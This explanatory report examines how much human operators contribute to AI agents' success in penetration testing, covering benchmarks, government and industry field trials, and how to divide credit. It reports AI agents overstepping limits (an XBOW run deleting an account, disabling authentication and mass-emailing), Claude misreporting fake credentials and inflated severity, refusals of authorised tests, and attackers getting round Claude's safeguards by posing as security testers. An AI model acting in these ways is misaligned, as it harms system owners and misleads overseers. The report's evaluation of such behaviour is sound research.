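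Longer runs sometimes help agents a lot. In April 2026, AISI found that models attacking a simulated network kept making progress as it raised their limit to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. But agents can also stall. Anthropic entered Claude in a contest in June 2025, and Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. A human operator could presumably help a stalled agent more than one that is still making progress.

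The test also didn't measure what the developers could do without their agent, so it can't show whether the team did better than both the developers alone and the agent alone. A person with reverse engineering experience might have solved the password challenge unaided. One student team solved it during the competition, possibly with help from AI.

The pair-hacking test shows that skilled operators could help a 2025 agent get past some obstacles when it was stuck. It provides little evidence of how often they could do so, and no evidence of how much the agent would have achieved in a better sandbox.

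### RAND's re-test with agents

Almost everyone in RAND's trial with people failed the harder challenges, but agents later solved every one in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues, who reported this in June 2026, used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

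Comparing the two studies doesn't show that people were holding the AI back, because the model, the interface and the person's role all changed between the two.

| | Trial with people | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot | Agent that runs its own commands |
| Person's role | Chose the steps and carried them out | Started the agent and dealt with hung processes |

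RAND could measure the effect of the newer models by giving them as chatbots to another group of novices. It could measure the combined effect of the interface and the person's role by running GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent on the same challenges. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that both effects can be large. The best agents outscored most student teams when both had access to the same models, and replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 3.5 cut the proprietary agent's total from 12 challenges to 3.

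RAND's agents also had some human help. An agent can get stuck waiting for a process that has stopped responding but hasn't closed, and someone at RAND worked around such processes. Without this intervention, a run might have failed even though the agent knew how to finish the attack. But a short program that closes any process after ten minutes without a response could often do the same job, and an operator who does only this contributes no knowledge of hacking.

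The solves weren't all independent either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved time and money. They see this as a security risk in itself, because a second attacker could reuse what the first one left behind on a system the owner hadn't fully repaired. The reuse also makes that run poor evidence of what the second model can do from the start. Researchers can prevent it by restoring the target to its original state before each run.

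Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the re-test. It is a reasonable one, given how little the researchers had to do.

### How far agents now get alone

By the end of 2026, unaided agents could do far more than the best agent in the student competition. The clearest record comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system with a route of seven steps. The results for May come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

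| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In a mid-2026 test reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, also completed The Last Ones at least once. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

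Zero Energy is much harder than the earlier ranges because AISI planted no route through it. The network has three separate groups of Windows machines, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. With no human help, the agents had to recover the administrator's password hash for the research systems, starting with a network connection but no login credentials. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A year earlier, the pair-hacking operator had done some work of this kind.

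Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one further GPT-6 Astra run doesn't count because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they skipped part of the break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

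An operator could hardly improve the solve rate on this range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which an agent with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do only about one time in 20. Its true rate is therefore probably above 78 per cent, which leaves at most about 22 percentage points for a person to add, and perhaps none. To find out whether operators still help, researchers would need a harder range or a different measure, such as time or cost.

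There is more room to save time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for one fast run. AISI suggested that a person steering the agent could improve the results, as could larger budgets and better software around the model, but it didn't test this.

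Whether steering would be worth paying for depends on how much time it saves. At $168 for 15.4 hours, the agent costs about $11 an hour, while a professional pentester costs $60 an hour according to the university network study. Each hour of the tester's attention would have to shorten the run by about five and a half hours to recover its cost in model fees. A client in a hurry might pay for steering even if it saved less time than that, and one who can wait until morning might not want to pay for it at all.

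Unaided agents still fail at many other tasks. The testing company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent of the easy, medium and hard challenges. An operator would have far more chances to help on these challenges than on Zero Energy, but Irregular's figures are for the model alone.

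## How much of the reported success was the person's work?

A comparison between a team and an agent is only useful if we know what each did. People often help "autonomous" agents in ways that never appear in the published score. In some studies of teams, the operator may already have known the solution.

### Where people help

People have to choose the target, and they usually check the findings before publication. In between, a person may split the goal into steps, type the commands, repair tools, restart a failed run and tell the agent whether an attack worked. If software could have done what the person did, the agent needed help, but not necessarily from an expert.

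| Human work | Example | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Naming one machine on a network of thousands | Sometimes, by trying every machine |
| Splitting the goal | Asking for a user account first and administrator rights later | Partly, with a fixed list of stages |
| Executing commands | Typing what a chatbot suggests | Yes, if the model has the right tools |
| Repairing tools | Supplying a missing password list | Often, if a developer foresees the problem |
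| Restarting | Making five attempts and counting the best one | Yes |
| Recognising success | Telling the agent that it isn't an administrator yet | Easily for a flag, less easily on a client's system |
| Discarding false findings | Deleting wrong reports before publication | Partly, with automatic checks |

Restarts are easy to overlook because the successful run contains no record of them. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of solving a challenge, five attempts will solve it at least once about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). CTF players may try again as often as they like, so counting the best of five attempts is acceptable, but readers need to know how many attempts were made.

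### PentestGPT and the people who ran its commands

The chatbots of early 2023 couldn't run commands, so every test of their hacking ability needed a person to enter them. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to keep that person's knowledge from affecting the result. They first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, whose known solutions they divided into 182 sub-tasks. The model suggested each step, and a certified penetration tester carried it out. The testers had to run even commands they could see were wrong, and report the results without comment.

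The testers still had to use some of their own expertise. They described images in words, worked out how to operate graphical programs, and corrected commands that the model had written for a different version of a tool. GPT-4 completed 5 of the 13 machines, Bard completed 2, and GPT-3.5 completed 1. The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already found. They also tended to pursue whatever had come up most recently and neglect other ways into the machine.

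Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT to fix these problems by dividing the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model. The reasoning module keeps a task tree, a nested list of everything the tester has done or might do. For example, "test the web service" might have "look for hidden pages" and "look for injection flaws" below it, each marked as completed, failed or still to do. The module picks the most promising open task.

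The generation module then starts a fresh conversation, so that details from the rest of the test don't affect its output. It expands the task into detailed steps and turns each step into an exact command or a description of what to click. The person carries out the instructions, pastes in the result and labels it as, for example, tool output or source code. The parsing module shortens this text, and the reasoning module uses it to update the tree. To guard against invented changes, the reasoning module checks that it has altered only the lowest-level tasks, and then the cycle starts again.

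On one practice machine, the tester needed to combine a service that accepted uploaded files with a website that displayed them. Plain GPT-4 found the upload flaw but didn't connect it to the website. PentestGPT switched between the two services, identified that they shared files, and gave the tester instructions for using them together in an attack.

With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved 6 of the 7 easy machines and 2 of the 4 medium ones, while GPT-4 as a plain chatbot solved 4 easy machines and 1 medium one. Without its reasoning module, PentestGPT completed 53.6 per cent as many sub-tasks as the full version did. Since a person ran the commands in all these tests, the differences are reasonable evidence that the software helped, but they don't show what any version could do alone.

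Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on ten machines then active on Hack The Box, with five attempts at each. They report four machines solved in one place and six in another, but their results for individual machines show that it solved five at least once. It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts. On 21 challenges from the picoMini CTF, it succeeded in 26 of 105 attempts and solved 9 challenges at least once, for 1,400 points. They rank that score 24th among 248 teams. These results were notable for 2023, but testers now have little reason to use the models that produced them.

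PentestGPT also gives its users more influence than the testers had in the first study. Users can question the reasoning module and change the task tree if they think the module has chosen badly. This makes sense in a tool for professionals, because models make mistakes, but it also makes a success harder to attribute, since a user who changes the tree is choosing the strategy.

### What happened when researchers restricted the tester

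Isozaki and colleagues saw this problem in a recorded demonstration, in which Deng used PentestGPT to break into a practice machine. Deng worked out that a firewall was blocking a tool, picked out the most useful part of the output for the model, and read an existing exploit and turned it into a working script. PentestGPT hadn't suggested any of these steps. The recording doesn't prove that this happened in the scored tests, but it shows how easily an expert can fill a gap without meaning to.

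Isozaki and colleagues built their own benchmark by using public solutions to divide 13 machines into 152 tasks. Two researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B under 25 written rules. They gave no hints, pasted in whole web pages without interpreting them, and usually allowed five attempts at a task. When they had to operate a program for the model, they were supposed to do only what someone without pentesting knowledge could do.

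When the model failed a task, the researcher gave it the correct command and result and moved on to the next, so the model was also tested on tasks it would never have reached alone. The category results add up to 65 of 152 tasks completed (43 per cent) for Llama and 52 (34 per cent) for GPT-4o. Neither model gained full control of any machine without failing a task along the way. If each task had an independent 43 per cent chance of success, the model would complete even a four-task machine only about 3 per cent of the time. A model can therefore do fairly well on individual tasks and still need a person to supply the missing steps to complete the attack.

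The rules also left room for expert judgement. If the model offered several commands for exploring the target, the researcher could choose one that would work. If only one of five commands were useful, a beginner picking at random would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing it, while a researcher who had the solution would always choose it. Isozaki and colleagues acknowledge that human bias may remain, and say they added rules after noticing differences between testers.

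The researchers also suspect that having a person in the loop favoured Llama. Llama gave more general advice, which led them to ask exactly what to run. If they're right, a person can change which of two models looks better without giving either a hint.

### AutoPenBench's guided agent

*AutoPenBench* tested GPT-4o as an agent that ran its own commands, first alone and then with sub-task guidance. Of the 33 tasks, 22 were exercises like those in a security course and 11 involved known flaws in real software. The agent solved 7 tasks (21 per cent) alone and 21 (64 per cent) with guidance.

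| Type of task | Number | Solved alone | Solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Known flaws in real software | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 33 | 7 | 21 |

Gioacchini and Mellia call the person who wrote the sub-tasks during each run the "human user". They and their colleagues had built the benchmark, including a reference solution for every task. If the user was one of them, or anyone else who had seen the solutions, that person knew how to complete each task before the agent started.

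The example sub-tasks closely follow the solution's stages. The user tells the agent to find the machine and its services, get in under a particular user name, look for a weak configuration, exploit it to become administrator, find the flag and submit it. Gioacchini and Mellia use almost the same six stages to score an agent's progress.

But on at least one task, the unaided agent started with much the same outline, including the user name, so the outline alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The user's corrections may have mattered more. After the agent had looked for a weakness, the user told it to keep exploring, which implied there was still something to find. Later the user told it that it had made a mistake and wasn't an administrator yet. The agent could have checked that with one command, so software might have made this second correction instead of the user.

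The instruction to keep exploring would have been harder to replace with software. It was good advice because the benchmark's designers had put a weakness on that machine. A pentester who gives the same instruction for a client's server may waste time, because the server may be secure.

The user's knowledge of the solution could also explain why guidance helped so much with real software. Alone, the agent identified the vulnerable application on only about 6 of the 11 machines, because it relied on a scanner's description instead of investigating the service. With guidance, it got past this stage on all 11. Someone who knows that the web service is vulnerable will naturally tell the agent to examine it more closely.

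Some of the gain may not come from human knowledge. The guided agent cleared its memory after each sub-task and kept only a short report, which Gioacchini and Mellia think helped it focus. A program could clear the memory and assign the agent six standard stages without a user. Testing that version would show how much of the gain came from the software.

Luck may have contributed as well. In one of the 14 extra tasks, the agent had to exploit a badly configured scheduled job. It failed alone and succeeded with guidance. But when Gioacchini and Mellia ran the unaided agent on this task ten more times, it exploited the flaw four times. At that rate, at least one of three unaided attempts would succeed about 78 per cent of the time.

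The 14 extra tasks are good evidence that GPT-4o could carry out many attacks when somebody laid out the stages and told it when it had gone wrong, but not of how much a typical operator would add on an unfamiliar system. Anyone with the reference solutions could in principle have completed all 33 tasks without the agent. The team completed 21, so its complementary gain over that person was 21 − 33 = −12. In the 2025 version of their paper, Gioacchini and Mellia call the 64 per cent success rate "a viable industrial path", which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

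### Fixed sub-tasks and graded hints

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 CTF challenges from four competitions, also measures agents with and without guidance. As Gioacchini and Mellia point out, its sub-tasks are fixed in advance. Each is a question with a known answer, and a guided agent works through them in order before it submits the flag. Every model gets the same help, so a better operator can't make one model look stronger, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly.

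A fixed script can still reveal much of the solution. From the question "Which file contains the leaked password?", the agent can learn that a password has leaked and that it should look in the files. The difference between the guided and unguided solve rates therefore measures how much the benchmark's plan helps the agent rather than how much an operator would, because an operator has to come up with a plan and can change it when the agent finds something unexpected.

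*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, on a university network. ARTEMIS missed several flaws that people found. The researchers then tried a GPT-5 version on four of those flaws with five levels of hint, from detailed information to just the name of the machine. It had up to two hours at each level.

| Flaw | High hint | Medium hint | Low hint | Informational hint | Machine only |
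|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database injection | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malicious script in a profile page | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Open remote console | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

ARTEMIS found the flaw in 8 of the 20 runs, and it found every flaw at least once. From this, the researchers conclude that it mainly struggled to recognise weaknesses rather than to exploit them. The results broadly support this, since it found three of the four flaws with the strongest hint but only one when it was told just the machine. Even the machine's name was a large hint, because the network had about 8,000 machines.

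The results are too irregular to show how much each level of hint helped. ARTEMIS found the profile-page flaw with a low-detail hint but missed it with a medium-detail one, and it found the remote console with the least help but not with the most. More detailed hints probably didn't make the flaws harder to find, and the researchers ran each combination of flaw and hint level only once, so these reversals may well be due to chance.

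The researchers also contradict themselves about the remote console, the TinyPilot flaw that agents missed in the main study. They write elsewhere that ARTEMIS found it with medium and high hints, but they also say that ARTEMIS submitted no findings in four of the runs. That count matches the table only if the high-hint run on the console was one of the four, so the table is more likely to be right. If it is, the graphical interface made the flaw harder for ARTEMIS to find, but not impossible.

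ARTEMIS often found a minor flaw on the right machine, reported it and moved on. An operator could help by telling it that the machine has a more serious flaw, but only if the operator has some reason to think so.

### When people hide what the agent can do

People can also make an agent look weaker than it is. In the tests of early chatbots, testers were not allowed to correct obvious errors, so one wrong option in an otherwise correct command could end an attack. An agent that runs its own commands sees the error message and can try again immediately.

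The limit of five attempts at a task could have had a similar effect. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, going from five attempts to fifteen raises the chance of solving the task from 67 to 96 per cent. Fifteen attempts may take an agent a few minutes, but few people would paste in fifteen versions of the same command, so the operator's patience limits the agent's score. Slow approval also limits the score when there is a deadline, because waiting leaves the agent time for fewer attempts.

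Refusals can hide even more of a model's ability. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Claude Code and another agent system, MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals and found real flaws in the same network. The two zero scores are therefore weak evidence of what the models could do. An operator who words a request badly could get the same result and wrongly conclude that the model can't hack.

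Gioacchini and Mellia found two more examples when they chose a model for *AutoPenBench*. They ran each candidate five times on one of the simplest tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview failed every time, mainly because it refused to take part. GPT-4o mini also failed every time, but it completed 55 per cent of the intermediate steps on average. Its main problem was the format of its answers, which a person or a short program could have corrected, although that might not have been enough to complete the attack.

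A skilled operator who knows the solution can make an agent look much better than it is, while a slow or inexperienced one can make it look worse. Unless the same model is also run without human help, readers often can't tell whether a team's score overstates or understates what the agent can do. RAND's trial of chatbots did not include such runs.

### How to separate the shares

Researchers should first log every intervention, recording what the agent had found so far, what the operator told it or did for it, and why. A count of interventions is not enough, since ten approvals may give the agent less information than one sentence naming the right machine. The log should also include work outside the chat window, such as looking up an exploit or deleting false reports after the run.

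A log records what the operator did but not whether it mattered. To test that, researchers could save the state of the test system just before an important intervention, then run the agent from that point several times without the intervention. If the agent usually succeeds anyway, the intervention probably saved time at most. If the agent always fails, the original success probably depended on the operator. This method works in a sandbox but rarely on a client's network, where nobody can restore every machine to an earlier state.

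A ladder of help can show what kind of assistance the agent needs. The lowest rung is no help at all. Above it might come repaired tools, the name of the machine, the type of flaw, the stages of the attack and finally the full plan. Researchers would give different runs different rungs at random and calculate:

Value of a rung = solve rate with that help − solve rate on the rung below

If repairing the tools accounts for most of the gain, the developers should improve the sandbox. If the agent succeeds only when told the type of flaw, it needs somebody who can recognise flaws. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent between two rungs, researchers would need nearly 100 independent runs on each. That many runs would be expensive with human operators but feasible with written hints.

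Researchers also need to compare the team with repeated runs of the agent alone at equal cost. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and a professional tester about $60, so the price of an hour of both would pay for a little over four hours of the agent alone. If each one-hour run has a 40 per cent chance of success, the rate in the scheduled-job task, at least one of four runs will succeed 87 per cent of the time. An operator who watches a single run has to raise its chance of success above that to justify the cost. If the chance is 5 per cent, at least one of the four will succeed only 19 per cent of the time, so an operator has far more room to help. If the agent makes the same mistake in every run, extra runs achieve nothing, and the operator's contribution is easiest to see.

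Finally, the operators shouldn't know the solutions. Researchers could recruit working testers who have never seen the challenges and give them the same brief as the agent. They shouldn't use the challenge designers, and should be cautious about using the agent's own developers, as in the pair-hacking test. Randomly assigning operators of different skill levels would also show what kind of help mattered. If beginners rescue as many runs as experts, the agent needed supervision but not hacking expertise.

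### Why a percentage of steps can mislead

Suppose an agent runs 199 commands against a client's network without getting in. The operator remembers from a meeting that nobody has updated an old backup server for years, and sends one message telling the agent to try it. The agent breaks in with its next command. The AI did 200 of the 201 steps, or 99.5 per cent, but the operator's message led it to the server.

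Now suppose researchers repeat the test many times. The agent alone gets in 5 per cent of the time. The operator alone, who knows about the server but works more slowly, gets in 10 per cent of the time, and the team 60 per cent. Removing the operator would lower the team's success rate by 55 percentage points, and removing the agent would lower it by 50. These drops add up to 105 points, more than the 60 to be divided between operator and agent, because most of the team's successes needed both.

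The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each member the average of what they achieve alone and what they add to the other. With A for the agent alone, H for the human alone and T for the team:

Agent's share = (A + T − H) / 2

Operator's share = (H + T − A) / 2

The agent's share is (5 + 60 − 10) / 2 = 27.5 points and the operator's is (10 + 60 − 5) / 2 = 32.5. By this rule, the agent gets about 46 per cent of the credit, although it did 99.5 per cent of the steps. Other rules would divide the credit differently, but any sensible rule must depend on what would have happened without each member.

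The agent's share of the steps also depends on how you count them. It would have risen above 99.9 per cent if the agent had repeated a useless command 1,000 more times, and fallen if the agent had combined most of its commands into one script. Neither change would have affected the result of the attack.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

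That estimate doesn't show how much the attacks' success depended on people. According to Anthropic, the people chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and got around its safeguards by pretending the attacks were legitimate security tests. They also approved important moves during the attacks. Claude might have done almost as well without those approvals if people accepted nearly everything it proposed, but if they often rejected its proposals or redirected it, their few decisions could have determined which attacks succeeded.

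The estimate may also leave out some of the human work. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have working login details that it didn't have, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to separate these from the real findings. Anthropic could study what the operators typed into Claude, but it may not have seen them research targets or check stolen data elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears and a policy interest in warning about AI-driven attacks.

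The estimate is more useful as a measure of saved labour. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, measured in hours, the same staff could run roughly five to ten times as many attacks as they could by hand. That would be a serious change even if every attack still depended on a few human decisions.

Anthropic could recreate the campaign's decision points on a simulated network, since nobody can rerun the campaign itself without its operators. At each point, Claude would receive the information it had during the campaign and choose the next move without approval. Anthropic could then compare the results with those of runs in which experienced operators choose.

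## Do the gains hold on real systems?

In field trials published in 2026, staff and AI models working together found real flaws in government code, a web browser and company networks. Hardly any of these trials also tested people without AI or an agent without people, so they show that pairing can work on real systems, but not that it works better than either alone.

### What a flag leaves out

A tester on a real system has to do more than find and exploit flaws. They also have to stay within the agreed scope, keep the system running, prove that each finding is real, judge how much it matters and explain it to someone who can fix it. Researchers have rarely tested AI on most of these other duties. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review of earlier research, identified only one real-world application. Most of the studies it covers dealt with discovery and exploitation,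 and few with preparation or reporting.

An agent can do well at one of these duties and badly at another. In May 2026, the security consultancy Doyensec published *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, for which it ran AI pentesting products from Aikido and XBOW on two web applications and checked every finding by hand. Aikido, which sponsored the test, reports that 4 per cent of its own findings and 3 per cent of XBOW's were false. But Aikido's product rated severity correctly only 69 per cent of the time, and XBOW's only 68 per cent. One XBOW run also crashed more than once, deleted a test account, switched off an authentication mechanism and sent over 4,800 emails.

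### The UK government's 407 findings

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons across nine UK government organisations. Staff used AI models to search the government's public code for flaws, with help from specialists at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. They produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model fees.

The teams divided the work differently. One built a chain of six agents, each of which read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the flaw was exposed, dealt with false reports and decided what to pass on. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the results to a model, which read the code, tried to combine separate findings into attack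 paths and judged whether each path was viable. A third wrote reusable instructions so that a model would audit every service the same way.

The organisers concluded that how the work was arranged mattered more than the choice of model. They also thought the best findings depended heavily on people, who broke the problem into parts and saw the wider context. Both conclusions are the organisers' judgement, since they don't report any test in which a team left out the person or changed only the model.

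The UK government does not say how many of the 407 findings from its AI hackathons were real. Some were new, and others were weaknesses staff already knew about and had protected by other means. The teams fixed all the critical findings, including a flaw that let an outsider run code on a government build system by posting a comment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", which is more than the government itself claimed.

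The model fees come to about £32 per finding. If only half the findings were real and new, each of those would have cost about £64 in fees. Staff time probably cost more, but the organisers don't report it. If 20 people had each spent four days on the exercise at £400 a day, for example, their time would have cost £32,000.

The exercise had no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI improved the results. The team that started with conventional scanners could have provided a partial comparison by counting the confirmed flaws it found only after adding the model. Even that result would apply only to reading code, which carries no risk of crashing a server or accessing someone else's network by mistake.

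### A five-step attack for under £150

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes something closer to a pentest. Over two weeks, staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences but held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or login details.

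AISI's staff tried three approaches: asking a coding agent to review the source code, running an autonomous agent inside the copy, and having a security researcher steer a model interactively. The researcher approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand while the model kept searching.

The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found the same kind of serious weakness in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to reach other users' work and data, without any action by the victim. One model found this attack for under £150 in fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

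The fee covers only the model's part. Engineers built the copy, chose the starting access and goal, and wrote the software that ran the autonomous agent. They then checked the findings against the code and the live system, in some cases after a second model had filtered them. Two weeks of work by several engineers would normally cost far more than £1,000.

AISI's field trial is one of the few to test both an unaided agent and a person working with a model. The person wasn't needed to discover the most important flaw it found. But AISI doesn't list everything each method found or how long each took, so nobody can calculate a complementary gain. AISI says that methods with more human investment gave more conclusive results, but that investment includes the engineering behind the autonomous agent, so this doesn't show that steering a model is better than letting it run on its own.

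There was also no group of testers working without AI. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the five-step attack, which is plausible, but they didn't do such a review to check.

### Trials by security firms and software projects

McKerchar's *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here's what it found* describes how testers at the security company Sophos gave an AI agent hacking tools and access to one of the firm's older networks. The agent helped produce 23 findings. Exploring the system that manages users and computers took three hours with the agent instead of three days. The agent also requested approval to rent a powerful cloud machine to crack a password.

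The time saved on that stage doesn't account for preparation, which took up most of the testers' time. They had to write instructions and build controls to stop the agent from doing harm. They can reuse that work, so a second test should need less preparation. They had also picked a network they hadn't tested for a while to give the agent a decent chance of success, so the 23 findings are weak evidence of what it would find on a network they test regularly.

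Palo Alto Networks reports a much larger gain. According to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), the company used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to scan more than 130 of its products and confirmed 75 flaws in a month, when it usually finds 5 to 10. Palo Alto Networks (2026) also claims that AI did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But hundreds of its best engineers assessed the models, and that many engineers would presumably have found more than 10 flaws without AI. The company also has an interest in the result because it sells a service that combines such models with its own experts.

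The most convincing before-and-after figures come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An AI system running Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them, which were fixed in a single release, and the same system found about 74 more using this or other models. Only about 37 came from Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it crash. The rise is too large to be ordinary monthly variation.

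Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, so the rise doesn't show how much the model would have achieved with a smaller staff. Mozilla also rates most bugs by the type of crash they cause and doesn't usually build an attack to prove that someone could exploit them. A pentester who reported a crash to a client would often have to provide that proof.

Security firms that publish their best results can make the gain look more typical than it is. Guido (2026), in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, says that his firm went from finding 15 bugs a week to 200 "on some engagements". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of the firm's engineers, using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, found hundreds of bugs in the project's first week. OpenAI, which makes that model, is a partner in the project. Trail of Bits offers each selected software project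 a full week of an engineer's time, so the total took a lot of expert labour.

One trial did include people working without agents. Shah, writing for Aikido in *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark*, reports that the company's agents found serious flaws that human testers missed in four live web applications. But the agents could read the applications' source code and the testers couldn't. Aikido argues that this is realistic because giving people the code takes time and money. The comparison may be fair for a client choosing between the two services, but it doesn't show whether agents or testers would do better with the same information. The trial also didn't test people and agents working together.

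A client can also add a second agent instead of a person. In the Doyensec test, Aikido says that its product found 49 confirmed flaws and XBOW's found 31, with three in common. By those figures, the two products together found 77 distinct flaws, 28 more than Aikido's alone. Part of that gain may come from giving only one of the products the source code. Still, if a tester adds five flaws to an agent's list, the client has to compare that with what another agent would have added for the same money.

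### How many findings survive a check

The share of findings that turn out to be real depends heavily on what the reviewers count. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and by May 2026 reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent to the project in November 2026.

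| Source | Findings checked | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | Valid finding | 90.6% |
| Anthropic | The same 1,752 | Confirmed as high or critical | 62.4% |
| Stenberg | 45, nearly all rated low | Any real problem in the code | 91% |
| Stenberg | The same 45 | Security vulnerability | 11% |

For curl, 41 of the 45 reports identified a genuine problem, but the developers considered only five of these (11 per cent of all reports) security risks and the other 36 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's scanner was therefore good at finding defects but poor at recognising which ones were security risks. One report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The 11 per cent is somewhat lower than it would have been because curl's developers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability.

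Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar problem with the severity ratings in Anthropic's public list of reported flaws. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also doubts Anthropic's accuracy figures because the list had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202).

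That comparison is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had withdrawn about 9 per cent of the 2,736 findings on the list, roughly what you'd expect if 90 per cent were valid. Most of the rest were still waiting for a fix, and maintainers may yet reject some. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects more generally that Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

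### What checking costs

Someone has to separate the real findings from the rest, and this can take much longer than the search. Let *f* be the share of findings that are false, *c* the hours a reviewer needs to confirm a real flaw, and *d* the hours needed to dismiss a false one. Then:

Reviewer hours per real flaw = *c* + *d* × *f* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose an agent runs for 6 hours and reports 120 findings, of which 40 per cent are false. A reviewer takes an hour to confirm each real flaw and an hour and a half to dismiss each false one, because showing that something can't happen is often harder. The 72 real flaws take 72 hours and the 48 false ones take another 72. One reviewer would need 144 hours, or 18 eight-hour days, to check all the findings.

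Making the agent twice as fast would cut the total from 150 hours to 147, while an automatic check that removed half of the false findings would cut it to 114. The team might still be worth paying for without these changes, because the agent and its reviewer together spend about 2.1 hours on each real flaw, while a tester who finds and proves 30 flaws alone in 80 hours spends about 2.7. But if 80 per cent of the agent's findings were false, the reviewer would spend 7 hours per real flaw, and the client would do better with the tester alone.

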